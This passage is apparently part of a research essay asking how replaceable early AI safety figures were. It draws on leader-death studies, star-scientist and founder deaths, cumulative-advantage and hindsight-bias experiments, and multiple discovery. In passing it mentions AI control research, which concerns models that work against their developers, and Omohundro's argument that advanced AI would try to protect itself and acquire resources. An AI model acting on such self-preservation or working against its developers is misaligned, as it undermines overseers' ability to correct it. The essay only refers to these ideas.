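| Spread of output | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.87 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| σ = 2 | 4% | 9% | 18% | 37% |
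| σ = 3 | 8% | 20% | 41% | 75% |

With σ = 2, the top 1% in hindsight produce about 37% of all output, but the 1% picked in advance with ρ = 0.5 produce about 9%. That is still nine times the average output per person, which could justify a costly search. But only about one in eight of those picked would belong to the true top 1%, and the typical pick would produce only about twice the overall average, because a few of those picked account for most of the group's output.

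Nobody has measured σ or ρ for AI safety, and the formula assumes that the predictor works as well at the extremes as in the middle. Daniel and Todd point out that a test may measure ordinary competence but miss whatever produces the rare exceptional performers. If so, the 9% is too high. In mathematics, there is some evidence that prediction still works at the top. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each extra point out of 42 is associated with 4.5% more citations later.

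### Counts within AI safety

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% appear on only one of these papers, compared with the 61% expected under Lotka's law.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of coauthors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of them. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, and 38% when they randomly rewired the network while keeping each person's number of links. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some people have many coauthors. Roytburg and Miller call the network extremely fragile because the top 1%'s share drops to zero when they remove the 100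 best-connected authors, but the same happens in both randomised versions.

Each organisation's share of AI safety papers looks small. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes that year's last conference. The MATS fellowship led 48 of the papers, or about 2%, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107, or just under 5%. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

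These counts favour recent academic work because they leave out the blog posts, reports and unpublished drafts in which much early thinking about AI safety appeared. Yudkowsky's influence, for example, would barely show up in them. The conference study leaves posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for possible future work. It also found only nine papers on AI control, which is research on keeping models safe even if they are working against their developers.

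*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selects four papers that shaped technical alignment research, each with more than 1,000 citations. Teams at a few AI companies wrote all four, and Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, each co-wrote three. This hints that a few people wrote much of the most influential work, but four papers chosen partly by expert judgement are not enough to measure how concentrated it is. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but an average doesn't show whether those citations are spread widely or belong to a few papers.

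*What holds AI safety together?* maps coauthorship across 200 papers that its authors hand-picked as the field's canon. People with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of those mapped but over 60% of the quarter who most often connect others. A commenter objected that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the published lists of similar programmes would bring in several hundred, many missing from the sample. A hand-picked canon is likely to make people who are already famous look central.

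### Dividing credit for shared papers

Those 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, or at least nine per paper on average, so any individual's total depends heavily on how credit is divided. Suppose a paper with 20 authors receives 1,000 citations. If every author gets full credit, each gets 1,000 and the total is 20,000. If they share credit equally, each gets 50. If only the first author counts, that person gets 1,000 and the other 19 get nothing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses equal shares to credit institutions, giving each a fraction of a paper based on its share of the authors. This prevents double counting, but it gives the person who had the idea the same credit as the person who tidied the data.

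Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with an algorithm that gives coauthors unequal credit, and the Q model still fitted, with slightly different parameters. The overall pattern among physicists therefore holds under both ways of assigning credit, but a particular person's place in it may change, especially in a field where many people have only one or two papers.

### What citations leave out

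Even if credit for citations were divided perfectly, citations would not measure counterfactual influence. A team that publishes a method a month before its rivals may collect nearly all the citations, even though the method would have appeared a month later without them. Someone who persuades a laboratory to delay a model may change a great deal and never be cited for it.

Citations also don't measure benefit. One of the four famous papers, published in 2017 by Christiano and five colleagues, is about training AI from human feedback. The method later helped turn language models into useful commercial products. Someone who thinks it made models safer and someone who thinks it sped up a dangerous race would interpret the same citation count in opposite ways. Researchers also cite work to criticise it. *What holds AI safety together?* considered using citations and decided against it, partly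 because their meaning is so ambiguous.

Daniel and Todd note that the top people's share of total impact makes sense as a measure only when nobody's contribution is negative. If three people have effects worth +10, +1 and −10, the total is 1, so the top person holds 1,000% of it. Daniel and Todd leave open how often harmful influence is heavy-tailed.

### Does impact follow a power law?

*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* accepts that it matters greatly whether an action helps, harms or does nothing, but rejects the idea that helpful actions differ vastly in impact. Its main example is the president of the United States, who can do many things that others cannot but needs Congress, officials and a favourable public mood to improve healthcare or respond to climate change. The essay also warns that talk of a few exceptional people can make everyone else feel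 useless and lead them to neglect work that succeeds only when many take part, such as voting and protest.

One commenter replied with the same example, noting that the president has to work with Congress, but there is one president and over 500 members of Congress, whose staff also help them. Another guessed that a president's lifetime impact is about 100 times that of an average member. Another guess in the same exchange was that, among people trying to do good, impact varies by two to four orders of magnitude between the 50th and 99.99th percentiles. The essayist felt unable to offer figures in return, but kept to the intuition that one or a few individuals cannot do all the hard work.

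A further reply was that a power law does not require a few people to account for most of the total, because that depends on the exponent. The top few earners do not earn most of the money, for example, but some people still earn far more than others, which matters for career advice. This answers the essay's intuition but does not establish that impact is distributed this way, and the figures in the exchange are guesses. The presidential example also compares posts, and a rival candidate might have used the same post in much the same way.

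## What changes when a leader or star scientist dies

To test whether a person was irreplaceable, we would ideally remove them at a random moment and watch what happened. Ordinary changes of leadership are a poor substitute because their timing depends on how the country is doing. Voters tend to re-elect governments during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If things improve under the successor, they might have improved anyway. A fatal heart attack or plane crash comes at a moment unrelated to the economy, so a lasting change afterwards probably comes from the loss itself.

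Looking at what changes after a death compares a person with whoever actually took over, so it directly tests how replaceable they were. But it covers only the years they would otherwise have had left. It doesn't capture the influence of an institution they had already founded or a book people had already read, because their death doesn't undo these.

### National leaders

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths to test whether leaders affect economic growth. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out 28 assassinations, since a failing economy might provoke one, and 20 deaths for which they could not isolate the change in growth. The remaining 57 leaders died of illness or in accidents. They were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar, and earlier growth did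 not predict when they would die.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, ignoring the year of the death. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more than usual. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², chance alone gives the difference between two T-year averages a variance of 2σ²/T. They divided each squared difference by that amount and averaged the results:

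J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. Jones and Olken found 1.31. Yearly growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a leader one standard deviation better than another adds

σ√((J − 1)/T) = 6 × √(0.31/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

Over ten years, that makes a country about 16% richer. The formula assumes that a successor is no more like the dead leader than anyone else. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, individual leaders matter more than the formula implies.

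A J this high would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. In a second test, which ranks each change in growth against the others in the same country's history, the figure is 2%. Both tests give stronger results for leaders who had served at least two years. When Jones and Olken treated the deaths as if they had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

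The average change in growth was almost zero, because some countries did better after a leader's death and others did worse. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique it rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4%. These are among the largest changes, and in many countries growth hardly changed.

### Constraints on a leader

The effect came from countries where leaders faced few checks. J was 1.62 among 29 autocrats and 1.00, the value expected by chance, among 22 democratic leaders. The autocrats' figure implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Within the autocracies, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it in the 15 with them. It was also much stronger where there was no legislature.

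A leader's power also seems to require an organisation that can carry out orders. Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had no effect in the poorest countries, even though most leaders there were autocrats. They suggest a weak state may limit what its leader can do.

These subgroups are small, and democracies differ from autocracies in how they choose and remove leaders as well as in how they restrain them. Democratic leaders may also have influence that the test misses. National growth is hard for anyone to shift, and if a party replaces its dead leader with someone who has the same aims, the test will find no effect even if those aims matter a great deal. After autocrats died, inflation changed noticeably, but there was no strong evidence of changes in public spending, trade or armed conflict.

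### Which leaders mattered

Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to identify which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth, using a method that education researchers developed to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They examined about 650 leaders who had served at least three years and could distinguish the contribution from zero for only about 45 of them.

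The difficulty is that growth during a leader's time in office also reflects luck and the country's usual performance. In the simulations that Easterly and Pennings ran, leaders' true contributions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, countries' underlying growth rates 1 point, and yearly luck 5 points. Suppose a leader serves six years, and growth is 3 points a year higher than the country's record under other leaders would suggest. To estimate the leader's own contribution, we multiply those 3 points by the share of the variation that leaders cause:

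1.5² / (1.5² + 0.4 + 5²/6) ≈ 0.33

The 0.4 is the variance from the country effect that remains after comparison with other leaders, and 5²/6 is the variance from luck averaged over six years. The best estimate is therefore about 1 point, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +3.4, so the leader may have done slight harm despite six years of remarkable growth.

In the simulations, treating growth under a leader as the leader's own effect produced a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that all leaders were identical produced a smaller error of 1.5 points, and the best available method reduced this only to 1.3.

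Of the 45 leaders on the list, Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, has the largest positive contribution to growth. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, has the most clearly negative one. Autocrats' contributions vary more than democrats', but growth in autocracies is also more erratic, so it is no easier to identify which autocrats affected growth. The list often changes when Easterly and Pennings use a different source of growth data.

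People who rank AI safety's pioneers by influence lack the common measure and decades of data that economists have, so a confident ranking deserves more suspicion than a general claim that some of the pioneers mattered.

### The loss to a star scientist's collaborators

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared 5,267 of their coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who had not died, giving more weight to papers in more-cited journals to account for quality. Coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline grew over time, became statistically clear after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing.

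A star might give colleagues ideas or help them get money and jobs. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found more support for ideas. After a star died, output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6% or 7% among the rest. Coauthors' output did not fall significantly more when the star had sat on grant panels or been unusually well connected, and former trainees' output did not fall more than that of others. The study could not rule out every kind of favour, such as speaking privately to a journal editor.

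### What outsiders did next

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), because a study of coauthors cannot show whether other people took up the work. They took 452 stars who had died while still active, about four in ten of them suddenly, and used a text-matching program to find papers on the same narrow topics as each star's recent work. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 subfields of stars who were still alive.

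After a star scientist died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Coauthors had accounted for only about 11% of the papers, so the increase from non-coauthors made up for the loss within five years. The total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

The outsiders' additional papers were disproportionately influential:

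| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

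Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Their papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-average citations and by about 4% after the death of a less-cited one. Stars rarely kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three had recently edited a journal. Outsiders also tended to enter a field less where the star's coauthors sat on grant panels or worked in a tight-knit group, though these last comparisons are only correlations.

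The two studies show that a scientist can be irreplaceable to close colleagues while the field replaces the lost output and changes direction. Interviewing only the colleagues would make the loss look permanent, while counting only papers would make it look as if nothing had happened. It is harder to say whether the new direction was better. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers displaced work in other subfields. And a star who discouraged newcomers late in life may have built the subfield.

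### Founders of companies

Evidence on company founders has shifted since an early study by the economist Hans Hvide, which found that a founder's death had almost no effect on a new firm's performance. Lien (2008) described that study in *Dead Founders* and concluded that founders matter for spotting an opportunity and getting started, but are on average easy to replace as managers.

Hvide's later work suggests the opposite. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) examined 16,127 Norwegian firms that each had a majority owner at the start, 205 of whom died. A founder's death reduced a firm's survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of bankruptcy relative to similar firms, and the affected firms had not recovered four or five years later. Losing a chief executive who had founded the firm did more damage than losing one who had not, so the disruption of changing managers cannot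 explain the whole effect. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) covered nearly 1,500 deaths and found that larger start-ups lost about 60% of their sales on average.

"Larger" is relative here, because most of these firms had only a few employees. In the 2015 sample, the effect was strong in firms with five to eight employees, but Becker and Hvide found none in the largest fifth. The effect was also weaker in firms more than seven years old. They cite research showing that the share prices of listed American companies rose on average when a founder who was still chief executive died.

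Replacing a start-up's founder differs from losing one to death, because investors can wait until they have a good successor. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) found that venture-backed start-ups that replaced their founders did worse, but perhaps because struggling firms are more likely to replace them. To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which altered the supply of outside executives. In that comparison, replacing founders appeared to improve performance.

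### How far the results apply to AI safety

The finding about outsiders probably applies least to AI safety's early years. American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, many of whom could move into a neighbouring subfield. In 2000, AI safety had only a handful of people, and if one had stopped work, there might have been nobody to take over for years. Now that most of the growth in conference papers comes from outside the dedicated safety organisations, a gap in an established research topic should fill much faster. Individual researchers should have become more replaceable as the field grew, though losing one would still hurt their closest collaborators.

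Concentrated funding could slow the entry of newcomers after a leading AI safety researcher dies. A newcomer to a medical subfield can apply to a large public agency, while a newcomer to AI safety may need the approval of one of a few donors. If the researcher's close colleagues advise those donors, the same ideas are likely to stay in favour. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that keeping newcomers out may even help a field early on, by letting people build on shared assumptions, so slower entry is not necessarily harmful. They also warn against applying their results to research that needs expensive equipment, where insiders are more likely to take over. Training the largest AI models requires such equipment, so successors in that work will probably come from inside the companies.

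The results on national leaders suggest that individuals matter most in AI where they control a capable organisation and nobody can overrule them. A company head with a majority of the votes should change more than one who answers to an independent board, and a donor who decides alone should change more than a member of a grants committee. An adviser to a democratic government should usually change less than a company head or donor with that much control. The head of a tiny nonprofit may face no checks and still have little effect because they lack staff and money. This prediction is plausible, but it rests on an analogy because nobody has tested it on AI organisations.

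Becker and Hvide's results imply that the sudden loss of a founder would hurt small, new safety organisations most, and that the danger would fade as they grew and aged. That seems a reasonable guide for a research group of six people, but it is a poor one for an AI company with thousands of staff. Sales are a doubtful proxy for safety in either case.

On average, the deaths of founders harmed young firms and the deaths of star scientists reduced their coauthors' output, but the deaths of national leaders left growth about the same. If large AI companies are more like autocracies than small firms, a change of leader should make their conduct less predictable, with improvement about as likely as decline. This will be hard to check. Jones and Olken needed 57 deaths and half a century of growth figures to find an effect near the edge of statistical significance. AI safety has far fewer cases,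 and most are resignations and dismissals, whose timing usually does depend on how things were going.

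## Experiments on luck, cumulative advantage and hindsight

With so few cases to count, people who argue about the field's past mostly tell stories about individuals. A writer starts from a result, such as a successful laboratory, and searches its founder's life for what set that person apart. This can mislead even when every detail is true, because the past happened only once and the writer already knows how it turned out. Experimenters can instead run the same events several times, or hide the outcome from some of the people judging those events.

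### Eight copies of the same market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of its 14,341 visitors came from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the site assigned each of them at random to one of eight "worlds". Each world's download counts started at zero and included only downloads made in that world. The songs and the mix of visitors were the same in all eight, so large differences between worlds had to come from chance and from visitors following one another.

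A song's quality was measured by how often people downloaded it when they could not see the download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts (2007) gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only an even chance of finishing in the top five for success.

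Seeing the counts also made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, the hits took a larger share of downloads than among people choosing independently. In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues made the counts harder to ignore by listing the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The hits then took an even larger share of downloads, and it became harder to predict which songs they would be. Someone who saw only one world might reasonably think its biggest hit was far better than the other songs, because so many people agreed on it.

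A young research field shares some of these conditions. In 2005 few people could judge an argument about superhuman machines on its merits, so it mattered a good deal who else took it seriously. But donors and researchers think longer about their choices than the teenagers in the experiment did about free songs, and they can check whether an argument holds up. The experiment shows that a few stars can emerge from candidates of similar quality when people follow one another, but not how much of the concentration in AI safety came about this way.

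### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Cumulative advantage is hard to detect in ordinary careers, because able people would keep succeeding without it. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separates it from ability by comparing Dutch scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant of €250,000. The funder ranks recent PhDs by score and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was nearly a matter of luck.

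| | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much from later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The gap between the best and the worst applicants was €450,000. Yet the narrow winners had not gained a lead in publications or citations.

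Some of the gap arose because narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than narrow winners did. Among those who applied, 26 of 59 narrow winners (about 44%) and 10 of 40 narrow losers (25%) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won the grant instead of 10%, closing a little under a third of the gap.

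A much larger replication by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect. It examined about 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Close to the cut-off, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones won a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. A statistical model of all the applications gave clearer results. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if they had won and a 29% chance if they had lost, but an earlier grant did not raise reviewers' scores. The Dutch gap was therefore probably unusually large, and early success seems to lead to later success mainly because winners are more likely to apply again. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, also found that winners attracted more money later, but no other overall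 difference in their academic output.

In AI safety, where early donors were few, a single refusal may have ended more attempts than it would in medicine or physics.

### Survivors and top performers

Suppose 1,000 equally able people campaign about AI risk, and each has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, such as a bestselling book or a donor who pays for an institute. Suppose also that 80% of them work obsessively and ignore ridicule. About ten people will succeed, and we would expect eight of those ten to have worked this way, along with about 792 of the 990 who failed. To a historian who interviewed only the ten, obsession would look like the cause of success. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from successes alone because failures are not recorded. A funder who searched for more people like the ten would find people with the same 1% chance as everyone else.

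Careful researchers can also be misled. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reported that scientists who narrowly missed a grant and later applied for another did more influential work than the narrow winners, as if the failure had toughened them. Traag and colleagues found the same pattern, but when they included the people who never reapplied, narrow winners and losers had similar citation rates. They suggest that losers with weak records tend to give up, so the losers who reapply are the stronger ones.

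In these examples, the top performers are at least as good as the others. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that they can be worse. This can happen when some people's results depend on luck or on their own earlier success much more than other people's do.

Suppose 1,000 able people succeed at 80% of what they try, and 1,000 less able people succeed at 40%. Everyone makes ten attempts. Half of each group work in a steady field, where the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The other half work in a runaway field, where the first attempt decides the other nine, because a success brings money and followers and a failure ends the career.

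| | Able | Less able | Able people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten successes, steady field | 54 | 0 | |
| Ten successes, runaway field | 400 | 200 | |
| Ten successes, both fields | 454 | 200 | 69% |
| Eight successes (steady field only) | 151 | 5 | 97% |

A person with eight successes is almost certainly able, but nearly a third of people with a perfect record are not. A perfect record mostly shows that someone worked in the runaway field. Founding a company or a movement resembles the runaway field more than publishing a series of papers does, so the most spectacular careers in AI safety may be weaker evidence of ability than some solid ones.

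### Knowing how it ended

People also misjudge the past because they know what happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read only this. Four other groups were also told which outcome had occurred, but each was told a different one, so three of the four received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

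Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, Fischhoff found that students thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened, whether or not it really had. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and changed them most for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

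The students also differed in how relevant they found the evidence. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this detail's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a biographer may treat a founder's quarrel with a teacher as very important, though nobody would mention the quarrel if the company had failed.

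In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. His review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), treats the bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study of 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, counts one success and two failures, though the two failures may be the same study. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 survey of 351 scientists presenting posters. Those who had registered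 their plans in advance found their results no more or less expected than the others did, and the researchers concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias probably does affect judgements of history, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

Psychologists distinguish two effects of hindsight. One makes an outcome seem foreseeable, so a person who became influential looks like someone any sensible funder would have backed, and a talent search seems more promising. The other makes an outcome seem inevitable, so concern about AI looks bound to have arisen whoever was involved, and the early advocates seem more replaceable. Barnett and colleagues argued that full automation was always coming in 2025, when capable AI already existed, so their argument should be discounted for hindsight as much as a biography that treats its subject as a hero.

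Suppose someone now thinks that, in 2000, there was an 80% chance of a sizeable AI safety field by 2025, or odds of four to one. If knowing the outcome doubled those odds, correcting for hindsight gives roughly two to one, or 67%. A factor measured on short passages about colonial wars may not apply to the history of a research field, and the correction cannot show that the field's rise was a fluke. Fischhoff notes that there is no clear way to assign a true probability to a unique event.

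### Early efforts that few people remember

To tell ability from luck in AI safety, we would need to look at people who tried something similar and had little visible effect. Several are easy to find:

- Mark Waser wrote a 2008 paper, cited in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), that proposed a universal system of ethics as a road to safe AI.
- The AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, convened a panel on the long-term future of the technology. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites its interim report, which Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman wrote in August 2009.
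- Self-Aware Systems was a small venture of the researcher Steve Omohundro.
- AIDEUS, a project on general AI, involved Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who worked at universities in Russia and France.
- The General AI Challenge was a competition run by staff of the company GoodAI.
- Road to AI Safety Excellence set out to build an online course.

The last four appear in Issa Rice's *AI Watch*, a database that listed 152 organisations when he last updated it in May 2023. Most newcomers to the field have probably never heard of them.

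Forgotten efforts can still have had influence. Two people from Road to AI Safety Excellence, Johannes Heidecke and Remmelt Ellen, also worked on AI Safety Camp, which still trains researchers. A third, Robert Miles, runs the most popular video channel on AI safety. Omohundro is much better known than his venture because of his argument that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources. Luck was also not the only difference between the efforts. MIRI lacked the AAAI panel's backing from an established society, but it kept recruiting people for twenty years, which a panel that writes a report does not do.

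A fair comparison list would include everyone who was trying to influence AI safety at a fixed date, such as the end of 2010, even if they achieved little. It would record the money, contacts and academic position each person had at the time, what they were trying to achieve, and when they stopped. Its compiler would choose a measure of influence before looking at the results, and would count harmful influence separately. It would also help to have readers rate each person's early writing without knowing who wrote it. Such readers would be hard to find for famous texts, and asking people to ignore what they know does not seem to work well.

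Surveys written before the outcomes were known are the best place to start. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed the proposals made by then. When an earlier version came out in 2013, MIRI said it had more than 250 references, so the early field had many more contributors than the handful people now remember. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points to Seth Baum's 2017 inventory of projects trying to build AGI, which includes their attitudes to safety. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a map with a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. *AI Watch* is broader, but it lacks an end date for 5,819 of its 7,982 positions, so a reader often cannot tell who left.

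### Repeated success and predictions on record

People who credit the early figures with ability can reply that some of those figures succeeded more than once. If each of the 1,000 equally able campaigners made two independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, an average of only 0.1 of them would succeed both times. Two or three people succeeding twice would therefore be strong evidence against pure luck.

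Repeat successes would be much weaker evidence against cumulative advantage than against luck alone. Suppose ten of 1,000 equally able people have a breakthrough, and the money and fame it brings raise their chance of a second to 25%. On average, 2.5 of them will succeed again. Now suppose that fame makes no difference, but ten of the 1,000 are brilliant and succeed half the time, while everyone else succeeds 0.5% of the time. There will again be about ten winners in the first round and 2.5 double winners. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases in which the second success didn't depend on the first, such as work that people judged without knowing who did it.

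Several people in AI safety have succeeded repeatedly, but few of their later successes seem independent of earlier ones. Bostrom's institute gave him a base for writing his bestseller, and Dario Amodei started Anthropic with colleagues he had worked with at OpenAI. *AI Watch* links Christiano to nine organisations and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to seven each. It also links Elon Musk to three and Stephen Hawking to two, because the count partly reflects who gets invited onto boards. Physicists' long publication records remain better evidence of lasting differences between people.

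Predictions recorded in advance avoid the problem of hindsight, as long as someone also counts the wrong ones. If 1,000 people each make one bold prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right and seem to have unusual foresight. The early advocates left an unusually large public record. In 2008, for instance, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would progress. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could suddenly leap far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and widely shared.

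Few of these early arguments came with probabilities and dates that a neutral judge could score. According to the 2013 survey, many researchers expected AGI within twenty to a hundred years, or between 2033 and 2113. The advocates clearly deserve some credit for taking powerful AI seriously when most researchers did not. It is harder to say how much they got right in detail, and a list of their successful predictions chosen today would have the same fault as the interviews with the ten campaigners. Ngo first thought the advocates were lucky and later decided they were also good, but he changed his mind after seeing how much AI had advanced, so hindsight may explain part of the change.

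## How often others reached the same result independently

In a case of multiple discovery, the second group's date shows roughly when the result would have arrived without the first group, so the first group brought it forward by at most the gap between the two dates. This holds only if the second group would have finished just as soon without the first. If the second group borrowed the idea, the first may have brought the result forward by much more than the gap.

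### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. Merton (1963) lists biographers, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had independently noticed that such discoveries occur. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining, though most people treat them as normal and simultaneous discoveries as a curiosity. For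 example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton thought that many discoveries have a single author only because publication stopped other people who were on their way to the same result.

Robert Merton still considered great scientists important. He described them as people who take part in many multiples, which are discoveries that more than one person makes independently. Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other scientists, so science could have done without him on any one of them, but replacing him entirely would have taken many people. Similarly, if a researcher makes ten discoveries, each a year before a rival, each becomes available only a year earlier, but the total gain is ten years of use.

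A long list of multiple discoveries does not show how often they happen, because it leaves out everything that only one person found, as the blog (Roughly) Daily points out. The technology writer Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton re-examined Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found inventors to be interchangeable, almost random. If that is right, and each possible discovery has one successful discoverer on average, purely by chance, then the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution. Under that distribution, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two, and 8% have three or more. Of the discoveries that are made, 58% have a single discoverer.

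Independent discoveries of the same result can therefore be common without being the norm, and a lone discoverer need not be exceptional. In this hypothetical world, no one else would have made the discovery, but the discoverer was there by chance, so no one could have predicted who it would be.

Two results counted as the same invention may also differ in the respect that matters most. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kilby joined the parts of his germanium chip with wires, while Noyce laid the connections directly onto silicon, which made mass production practical. Without Noyce's work, the integrated circuit would still have been invented in 1959, but perhaps not in a useful form.

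### Five results in AI safety

| Result | First publication | Next publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 2012 | June 2017 | roughly 60 months |
| Scaling laws | December 2017 | January 2020 | 25 months |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | September 2023 | October 2023 | under 1 month |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | October 2025 | none |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | none known | |

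These results are well known, so they cannot show how common multiple discovery is in AI safety. They are more useful for showing what a gap between two dates can hide.

### Learning from human preferences

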